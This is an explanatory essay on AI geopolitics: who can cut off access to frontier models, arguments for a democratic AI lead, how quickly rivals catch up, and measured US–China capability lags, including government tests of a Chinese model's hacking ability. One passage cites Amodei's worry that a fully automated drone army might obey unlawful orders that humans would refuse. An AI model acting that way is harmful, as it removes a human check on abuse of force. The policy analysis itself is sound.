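# Should the United States or the West seek an advantage in access to advanced AI, and who should control it?

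## What is access to advanced AI, and who can grant or withdraw it?

Access to advanced AI is the ability to use the most capable current AI systems, either by running them on one's own computers or by reaching them over the internet. A small number of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build those systems. Everyone else uses them on terms set by the companies, which the US government has sometimes overridden since 2026. People who debate whether the United States or its allies should seek an advantage in access often mean different things by "advantage".

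### Training, weights and compute

A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a doctor's notes, into an output, such as a letter to the patient. *Initial key guiding principles for the use of generative AI in healthcare* (2025), from France's health authority, HAS, describes how the system analyses large data sets, derives probabilistic rules from them, and uses the rules to generate similar content. Deriving the rules from data, instead of writing them by hand, is called training. Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with that file can run and alter the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time.

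Training and running a model both take compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. They also report that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

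Most people have hosted access to AI. The owner keeps the model's weights on its own or rented servers, and users send questions over the internet and get back only the model's outputs. The owner can cut users off. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and nobody can recall a copy once it is out. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that holders of the weights can run a model without restrictions, modify it, or study it to build a competitor.

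Even with open weights, not everyone can run a model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up for serving it uses 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most hospitals and many countries do not own hardware like this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) divides the world into a "Compute North" with chips fit for training, a "Compute South" with chips fit only for running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither.

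### One hospital, five parties that can stop it

French hospitals already use American AI models. Microsoft's *CHU Montpellier* (2025), a promotional page, describes how Montpellier University Hospital, which has 12,000 staff, produces patient documents using OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud. Staff come to rely on such tools quickly. At another French university hospital, 60 per cent of those using Microsoft's AI assistant were no longer prepared to work without it, according to preliminary results that the public hospitals' federation presented in FHF (2026).

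The Lyon hospital's software sends each request to a cloud provider's data centre, where the model company's weights run on a chip supplier's hardware.

The model company can stop the service within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order to bar foreigners from its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both for every customer. A company can also do this without an order. It can ration scarce capacity, change its licence terms or decline to serve a jurisdiction, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) sets out. A hospital using the disabled models would not necessarily lose everything, since Anthropic's older models remained available in June. But law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company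 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a substitute model may need fresh validation and another review of data-handling rules, which would probably take a hospital longer than an afternoon.

The cloud provider can suspend an account about as fast, and the loss may be wider, because the hospital's documents and office software often sit on the same cloud. But the provider cannot keep a model running after its owner withdraws it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in June, businesses that reached Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost them when everyone else did. The hospital might not even know that it depends on an American model, because it may have bought its software from a European firm that relies on one. *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) describes one such firm, Lovable,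 a Swedish software company whose product sends its users' requests to models from Anthropic and Google.

A chip supplier can withdraw access only more slowly. It can mainly refuse future deliveries, so the effects would appear over months or years, as data centres failed to grow or to replace worn-out equipment. Switching suppliers is also slow. Even if a rival chip exists, moving to it can mean rewriting software and retraining engineers, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains.

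The US government can cut off a foreign hospital's access to a model without contacting the hospital. Export law applies to the company that runs the model, and Just Security interprets the law as treating that company as the exporter of whatever its closed model produces for a foreign user. The Commerce Department can send the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for stated exports. In June the department allowed ninety minutes to comply, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq. The law also covers "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so a French doctor on a fellowship in Boston could lose access along with colleagues in France. The government also has slower options, such as limiting chip sales or the use of American cloud services.

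French and European authorities can forbid the hospital to use a model, but they cannot make anyone supply one. Under the EU's data-protection regulation, a national regulator may ban a particular use of personal data. Italy's regulator did so with ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users within days. Certification is a more gradual form of control, and France added its first two AI criteria to hospital certification in September 2025 (CNIL, 2026). *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) cites the European Commission's July 2026 action plan, which acknowledges that companies develop frontier AI chiefly outside the EU and that opaque processes often determine who gets it. Europe does have some leverage over supply, because American AI depends on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. Withholding them would eventually hurt American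 AI, but it would not help the hospital in Lyon that week.

Washington can cut off the hospital's access to AI, but that doesn't mean it wants to. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) calls European alarm overblown, arguing that the June order was a hasty response to a suspected security flaw and that a government trying to coerce its allies could do so at less cost to its own most profitable companies. That seems right about motive, but it gives a hospital manager little to plan on. The models still became unavailable, and Reiners also reports that the EU asked Washington to guarantee future access and didn't get a guarantee.

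A hospital can get some protection from a cut-off by running a model in-house. The Paris public hospitals' AI charter, AP-HP (2025), describes how a French chatbot such as Mistral's might run inside the hospital network instead of on its maker's site, but says that no such service existed there yet. Lyon's public hospitals belong to a regional group that CNRS (2024) lists among 32 partners in a project to build a French language model for health care. With this kind of fallback, Lyon's hospitals could keep writing letters during an American cut-off, though probably with a weaker model and on imported chips.

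### Use, early use, lead, control, exclusive control

The words "access", "lead" and "control" cover at least five different conditions, and a country can meet one of them without meeting the next.

France has access to good models, but not early access. GPT-4o had been available to the public for a year when Microsoft published its account of Montpellier.

Britain has had early access to an advanced AI model without leading in AI development. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, helped test the safeguards of Fable 5, an American model, in the weeks before its launch. It could do so because Anthropic allowed it.

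A lead is the time by which one country's or company's best AI is ahead of another's, and it does not necessarily bring control over users. China leads in open-weight models. The highest-scoring one on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese report on measurements by the engineer Sebastian Raschka. Neither Moonshot nor Beijing can take back the copies that people have already downloaded. Beijing could stop the next version from being published, and China's lead would then come with control over who can use that version.

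The United States controls who may use American models, as it showed in June, but it is not the only country with the underlying capability. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out two weeks after Fable 5 returned to foreign users, and it scored within three points of Fable 5 on a widely used index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Washington could keep foreigners from using Fable 5, but it had no means of keeping them from using Kimi K3.

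From here on, exclusive control means the power of one small group to decide who may use the most capable AI, and for what, without anyone else's consent. This is narrower than national control, because a country could be far ahead of its rivals and still divide that decision among a legislature, courts, regulators and several competing companies. The June order fell between the two. Officials acted without asking Congress or the allies, but Anthropic could have gone to court, and Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, did sue.

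### How exclusive, and for whose benefit?

Exclusive control can cover only some of a model's capabilities. Greenberg Traurig explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards and goes to far fewer customers. Those customers' exclusive benefit is therefore mostly freer use of the model for work such as finding software flaws. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*, reprinted from The Economist, compares this with the United States keeping the F-22 fighter for itself and selling its allies the F-35. The article predicts that the United States will likewise keep the best AI capabilities, offer allies the next best and leave the rest of the world with a handicapped version.

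It also matters whom a restriction shuts out and for how long. The 12 June order applied to all foreign nationals. Two weeks later, DW reported, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American cybersecurity firms, which left most Americans without it too. Four days after that, it lifted the controls altogether. An earlier rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration rescinded before it took full effect, would have favoured eighteen close allies, almost entirely restricted access for countries under arms embargo, and capped computing power for everyone else. An argument for keeping hacking tools from China for six months does not by itself justify keeping a medical model from people in Lyon indefinitely.

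It is just as easy to be vague about who benefits. Speakers move between "America", "the West" and "the democracies" as if these were one group. The United Arab Emirates is neither Western nor a democracy, but it has a framework with Washington for a vast AI campus. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. France is a Western democracy, but its users lost Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. India is a democracy that few people would call Western. Even "American" is ambiguous. The June order applied by nationality, so it covered foreign engineers at Anthropic's own offices, and an advantage for American companies or officials may not reach American citizens.

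### Who builds frontier models

At the start of December 2026, the strongest models on public sale come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (the Gemini 4 family). In July, Artificial Analysis also placed models near the frontier from two other American companies, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Meta, and two Chinese ones, Moonshot and Z.ai. Alibaba and DeepSeek are the other Chinese companies often mentioned. No European company is in this group. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an April 2026 ranking in which all fifty of the top models came from the United States or China, a count that leaves out France's Mistral.

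These are the models that outsiders can use. The leading companies run more capable systems internally and give a few customers versions, such as Mythos, that the public cannot use. A comparison of public models can therefore leave out some of the systems available to a company, or to a government with a claim on that company.

The first claim to weigh is that democracies are safer and richer if they have the most capable AI before their rivals do. The second is that such a lead would itself threaten the citizens and allies it is meant to protect if only a few American companies or officials held it.

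## Why might it be good for democracies to have the best AI first?

The case for getting the best AI first has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will be a main source of economic and military power.
2. A country that is ahead can turn its lead into an advantage before its rivals catch up.
3. The leading democracies would use that advantage better than their rivals would.
4. Policy can secure the lead at an acceptable cost.

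If all four claims are true, democracies have good reason to get ahead and stay there. Politicians usually state the first and take the others for granted. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in April 2026, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over", according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. Fuller versions of the argument come mostly from people who build or invest in AI.

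### From the Gulf War to a country of geniuses

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the best-known early version of this argument in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had fired him that April after he raised security concerns. He later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University, and he profits if investors come to share his view of how much AI will matter.

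Aschenbrenner writes about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts. He expects billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. If AI does compress a hundred years of progress into ten, each year of lead is worth about ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's.

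He also wanted the lead because a country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could spend some of that time making its systems safe. Once an American victory looked certain, Washington could also offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

Some details of Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument are out of date. He rated Chinese models as at best equal to those of second-tier American labs, which is no longer true after Kimi K3. But he also warned that China could catch up by building faster and stealing methods, and his main argument still stands.

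Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a new version of this argument in June 2026, the same month that Washington cut off foreigners' access to his company's best models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he predicts that another year or two of progress at the present pace will probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines 100 million of these geniuses. Ten million could work on each of military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science, leaving 50 million for other work. A country without such AI, or even one three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

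Amodei offers the 100 million as an illustration and does not derive it. But it shows why he puts AI in a different class from a new missile or aircraft. The owner can move the same system from one task to another, so a lead in AI would be a lead in many fields at once. The comparison between Marines and swordsmen is harder to defend. About five centuries of weapons development separate the two, while at Aschenbrenner's rate a three-year lead would be worth about thirty years.

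### Amodei's coalition

Amodei wants a coalition of democracies, not the United States alone, to hold the lead, and he proposes six goals for it. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so that companies face compatible standards and police and intelligence services can track misuse together. They would spread AI's benefits, for instance by aligning drug approvals so that AI-designed medicines reach patients sooner. They would defend one another, producing enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing capacity for the whole group. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. They would also cooperate on employment, because a jobs crisis in one country can spread to others.

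The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards. The benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out would both grow steadily. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. Ideally, every country would eventually join.

The essay does not name anyone who would decide whether a country meets the standards, or who would act when a member stopped meeting them. This is a serious gap because the United States might not meet them. Amodei's domestic safeguards include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to buying citizens' data from private companies for mass analysis. He writes that current American law permits such purchases. The sharing arrangements are also incomplete. They provide for chips and machines, but none of the six goals guarantees members the use of one another's models, which French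 users lost that same month.

Anthropic would gain from much of what Amodei's essay proposes. Denying chips to China holds back Anthropic's competitors there, and mutual defence would mean governments buying a great deal of AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Anthropic already has a Pentagon contract worth up to 200 million dollars. It also reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, have accused the company of stoking fear to win favourable regulation. But Amodei's essay also asks for some things that would go against Anthropic's commercial interests, including a government power to block unsafe models, and it concedes that companies cannot safely have sole charge of AI either.

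### Clayton's case for being first

The American government says much less about allies when it makes this argument. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House "Super Intelligence Force", named with the president's preferred term for AI. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). He argued that coming second would increase both known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries, and that coming first would help the government deal with those risks for the American people.

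Two weeks later on CNBC, Clayton tied many of the risks to computer security and digital infrastructure, from water and electricity to national defence (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). He named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries with significant technical ability and said the United States had to stay ahead of them. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, he added that the country had to "lead and lead responsibly". KIOS's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he had already rejected a pause in development because other countries would carry on.

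Clayton asserts this risk more than he argues for it. He does not explain how long a lead has to be, or why a well-defended country that came second by a month would be in danger. He also has an official stake in the answer, because the more the lead matters, the stronger the case for giving his group authority. Trump created the group to keep America in the lead, and it must recommend within 120 days what role the federal government should play, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Still, Clayton's worry about water and power systems points to a more modest reason for being first that does not depend on dominating anyone.

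### Getting the model to defenders first

Software contains flaws that nobody has found yet. A model that is good at finding them can help both attackers and the people who maintain the software. If the maintainers get the model first, they can find and fix many of these flaws before attackers obtain an equally good one. Even a temporary head start can do lasting good, because the repairs remain in place after it ends.

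The Miami Herald reported that Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair called Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting in April about a model of this kind, Anthropic's Mythos, which the company was releasing to only a few organisations.

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept part of this reasoning, although they oppose most restrictions on AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they agree that testing models before release could give defenders more time. As a precedent, they cite the automated tools that have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download these tools, they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

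Banks and software companies can fix their systems within weeks, but schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies often lack the staff. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and object that the lead may therefore run out before the weakest organisations have installed any fixes. They would put public money into those organisations and treat restricted access as a short-term help at most.

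The defensive argument also gives little support to restrictions by nationality. Hospitals in Lyon and Chicago may run the same software, and the person who maintains it may live in a third country. The June order barred every foreign national, so it shut out foreign defenders along with foreign attackers. The defensive argument instead supports a head start of some months for the people who maintain important software, wherever they live. The next section covers how much such head starts have achieved.

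### Inventing a technology and using it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks advocates of the larger argument, about national power, misunderstand how a better model makes a country richer or stronger. In an interview for the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he contrasts an "innovation sprint" to build the most powerful system with a "diffusion marathon" to spread AI through the economy over decades. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and Ding argues that such technologies raise national power through long-run growth once ordinary firms use them. He notes that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but by 1970 the United States had spread it more widely. Even in the United States, the productivity gains came four decades after the first dynamo because they depended on other inventions, such as the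 steam turbine.

By this measure, a year-old model in a hospital with 12,000 staff may do more for a country than a record-breaking model that few people can use. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the point with electricity. Thomas Edison may have won that race, but every developed country now has electricity. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise argues that the country that builds the most advanced models first won't necessarily gain the greatest economic and military advantage.

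Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar view with a different argument in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. A new capability has to become a product, firms have to reorganise their work around it, and regulators have to allow it. These steps are slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, though it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

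The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, quotes both examples in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and answers that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. While hospitals were still discussing sepsis software, doctors were already using ChatGPT, and in one study 76 per cent had used it for clinical decisions. The group adds that its forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Amodei reports that AI models already write most of the code at the major AI companies.

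The case is less clear for armed forces. The AI Futures Project cites 800 million dollars in Pentagon contracts with four AI companies, but contracts don't show that AI has produced working weapons. The coalition won the Gulf War with equipment it had already built and trained on, so Aschenbrenner's analogy holds only if AI speeds up factories and training as well as research. He expects robots to do this. Delays can also be long in medicine, where Amodei himself writes that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. Unless regulators move faster, a three-year lead in designing drugs could end before the first of those drugs reached a pharmacy.

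Both diffusion arguments have limits, which their proponents acknowledge. Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that his findings concern economic growth and have less bearing on other ways AI might affect national security. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. The objections therefore weaken the claim that being first makes a country richer much more than the claim that it can make a country safer, or more dangerous to others.

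People who think diffusion decides the contest disagree about who is winning. Ding said in an interview with The Wire China that the United States was better than China at spreading key technologies, though he now says the Trump administration has hurt this ability more than it has helped. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment, with AI in its ports, power grids and hospitals. If Stimson is right, China could lead in using AI even if the United States has better models.

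### How long does a rival need?

A lead is more valuable the longer it lasts. In April, Bessent put America's lead at only three to six months, even while arguing that the country was comfortably ahead. At Aschenbrenner's rate of ten years of ordinary military progress per year, that lead would amount to two and a half to five years of progress. This would be militarily useful, but far smaller than the advantage the US-led coalition had in the Gulf War.

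*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) explains why leads in AI tend to be short. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a leader moves faster, its followers may therefore move faster too.

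The main reply is that AI could begin to improve itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the best models double in capability every six months and that China is six months behind. The best American model is then twice as capable as the best Chinese one, and stays so while both countries keep that pace. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month gap equals six doublings, a factor of 64. If progress slows instead, the two countries converge.

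Arbel and Tokson accept that such a loop could create a durable lead, but they doubt it would. They argue that returns in technology usually diminish and that electricity and hardware would still limit both sides. The AI Futures Project expects such a loop within two to ten years. The claim that a short lead is decisive depends more on this unresolved dispute than on anything else.

Even a 64-fold advantage would not last unless the leader acted on it. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could "win" permanently only by disabling its rival, through conquest, the destruction of its research or the threat of annihilation. They find this morally abhorrent, and they doubt that AI could neutralise China's nuclear forces, many of which are hard to reach through computer networks. Aschenbrenner's bargain with Beijing would be a gentler way to use a temporary lead, but it would still require China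 to believe that it has lost and to trust the winner's promises.

It is also unclear whether China is racing the United States to build the most advanced AI. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, finds little public evidence that the Chinese state sees a breakthrough to human-level general AI as a serious medium-term threat. Chinese policymakers seem more interested in adopting AI. If so, the United States could keep a lead more easily, but would also need one less urgently.

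### Would democracies use it better?

AI would give power to China as well as to democracies, so the case for democracies having the best AI first depends on the belief that they would use that power better. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, so he trusts democracies because they allow dissent, competition and the correction of mistakes, rather than because their values are better. He also worries that a dictator with superintelligence could command a perfectly obedient robotic police force and no longer fear the coups and revolts that have ended earlier dictatorships. Amodei shares the worry that AI could make repression permanent.

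There is already some evidence of how rivals use AI. Frudd describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic found that the Iranian regime had used its models to track and target US Navy ships, and that an operation linked to China had used the models to track Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and try to recruit them as spies. Anthropic has an interest in this subject, but the cases are specific. They support the fear of what authoritarian governments would do with better AI, but they also show that an American lead did not stop those governments from using American AI.

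Aschenbrenner trusts democracies because their mistakes can be corrected. That reason would no longer hold if American courts and the legislature lost the ability to stop the president. The United States and its rival would then each be free to use the strongest AI as they liked, and the only reason to prefer one government would be the character of the people in office. Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and he would give courts or a legal review panel an off switch. The Decoder reports that he rules out AI-driven mass surveillance and propaganda against a democracy's own people but accepts the same tools against autocracies.

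Defenders of the lead reply that a government that wanted to oppress its own citizens could do it with the world's second-best AI, so giving up the lead would not protect Americans. They add that a person in Taiwan might still prefer a damaged American democracy in front to the Chinese Communist Party. Both points seem right. They show that the danger at home comes mainly from who controls the AI inside the country and much less from how far ahead the country is. But the third premise then holds only as long as the democracy's checks do, and a lead does not by itself preserve those checks.

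People outside the West have a different reason for doubt, since they did not choose the leader and cannot vote it out. In its introduction to *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an August interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, the Chinese site Guancha describes nearly a decade of American measures, beginning with the blacklisting of the telecoms company Huawei, as a campaign to contain China's high-technology industries. *AI and data governance not zero-sum game* (2026), a column in Pakistan's Frontier Post republished by QOSHE, criticises Washington for treating technology as a contest that one side must lose. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the American approach could provoke a conflict and wreck work on common safety rules. Trump gave such critics evidence in September, when he said he did not want to work with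 China's president on governing AI, as Cybernews reported.

The complaint about containment shows how Amodei's coalition may look from outside. A system that makes life "less and less attractive" for non-members will seem to them like pressure, whatever its members intend, and a government that feels contained has a stronger reason to build its own chips. The complaint does not show that Beijing would use a lead well, and a Chinese publication working under censorship could hardly discuss whether Beijing would use one badly.

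### What it costs to stay ahead

Amodei believes policy can preserve the lead, and he says American export controls on chips and chipmaking machines are a major reason for it. He wants Congress to tighten the controls by passing two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH. Chips are a sensible target for such a policy. Arbel and Tokson, who doubt that most leads in AI would last, acknowledge that the West has stayed ahead for decades in the most advanced chipmaking machines and in stealth aircraft, because these depend on factories, huge investment and skills that nobody can copy from a paper.

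Export controls also give China a reason to do without American technology. According to a discussion published by the Harvard Kennedy School, DeepSeek has optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, a sharp break with its earlier models. The discussion raises the question of what would happen to American influence if the two companies exported the combination to poorer countries, where price matters most. Nor do the controls stop American companies from using Chinese models. According to the Frontier Post column, Cursor, a popular American programming tool, has adopted one called Kimi K2.5.

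Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip controls as a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree. Keeping capable models from adversaries altogether would take much broader restrictions, including licences for releases, limits on open-weight models and perhaps limits on the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once treated encryption software as an arms export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and officials later undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The comparison is imperfect, since encryption mainly protects people and a frontier model can also be used to attack them, but it gives reason to doubt that officials can judge in advance how a technology will be used.

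An assessment of the race for AI also has to include what a country gives up to move quickly. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) proposes measuring a nation's gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country could have the best models and still fall behind. Whether pursuing a lead makes accidents more likely is disputed, and a section below covers that question.

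### A lead for whom?

The premises do not all favour the same holder. If AI brings power and a lead can be turned into advantage, China has equally good reason to want to be first. Chip controls, the most practical way of staying ahead, depend on Dutch machines as well as American designs, which favours a group of countries over the United States alone. The belief that democracies correct their mistakes favours countries whose legislatures and courts can still overrule the people in charge of AI. It is a poor argument for leaving the decision to a few officials, because secrecy and sole authority remove the oversight that was supposed to make democracies safer. Clayton's statement supports an American lead, but he does not explain why the government should hold it without its allies.

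None of this is a reason for one company to be ahead of the others. America's lead over China is the distance between the best American model and the best Chinese one, and it is the same however many American companies have reached that level. Companies nonetheless like to present their own success as the nation's. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War".

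## How large is the American lead, and what has it been worth?

Most later measurements of the American lead fall in or near the range of three to six months that Bessent gave in April 2026, but they compare different models on different tests.

### Converting points into months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

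In early August 2026 the best American score was 162.48, for Claude Fable 5, and the best Chinese score was 157.33, for Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, the 5.15-point difference is equal to about 4.4 months.

Release dates give a second estimate, which does not depend on the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to score at least as high as Kimi K3, came out 133 days before it, which is also about 4.4 months. The table applies the same method to four other Chinese models, using Epoch's scores.

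| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 months |
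| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |

These lags are less precise than they look. Epoch gives each score a margin of error, and the ranges for Fable 5 and Kimi K3 overlap slightly. Within those ranges, the two models could be level or Kimi K3 could be 11 points behind, a lag of more than nine months, though neither extreme is likely.

The conversion from points to months is also rough. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points between January and May. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal nearly seven months. One likely reason for the mismatch is that scores rise in jumps, so a new release can widen the gap by several points at once.

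A jump of this kind came in November, when Epoch's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a gain of 11.5 points over Fable 5 in five months, about twice the usual pace. Subtracting Kimi K3's score from 174 and dividing by the usual 14 points a year would give a lead of 14 months. That is far too long, because Moonshot had released a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, and because each point represents less time when progress speeds up.

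Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that held the top score in that period was American. The lags of mid-2026 were short compared with the seven-month average.

### Why other estimates differ

Sebastian Raschka's December analysis covers open-weight models. According to HeadTopics, he takes the date a model's weights became public and finds the first closed model that had already scored as high. He uses a fixed early version of an Artificial Analysis index so that scores from different years are comparable. In *开放权重模型比较*, Artificial Analysis describes that index as a statistical estimate of general capability across its tests.

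Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. Most of the open models Raschka examined started out two to six months behind. He puts Kimi K3's lag at 95 days, against 133 on Epoch's index. He started counting some days later, when Moonshot published the weights, which would make the lag longer, so the difference must come from the tests and from how each index combines them.

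The lag of open-weight models is only an approximate measure of China's lag. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November, is closed, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes, so Raschka's method leaves it out. Companies are also waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that @IT summarises in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Part of an open model's lag may therefore result from a business decision.

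The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave a longer estimate in May, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, as The Decoder reports in *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model to date. But on Epoch's scores, which also put V4 Pro more than eight months behind, Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, was only five months behind. Much of the apparent conflict between the eight-month and four-month estimates comes from the choice of model.

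The rest comes partly from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on tests whose questions are private, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train a model on the questions in a public test, either deliberately or because the questions are on the internet. If that explains the difference, private tests are a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's model did worse in private testing than the company's report suggested.

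The gap is wider still in hacking, a field that matters to governments. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results. One benchmark, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures how far a model gets towards a working attack when given a known software flaw. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent on this benchmark and Kimi K3 32.2 per cent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

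Even this gap has been narrowing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the British institute's finding that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the institute made the measurement.

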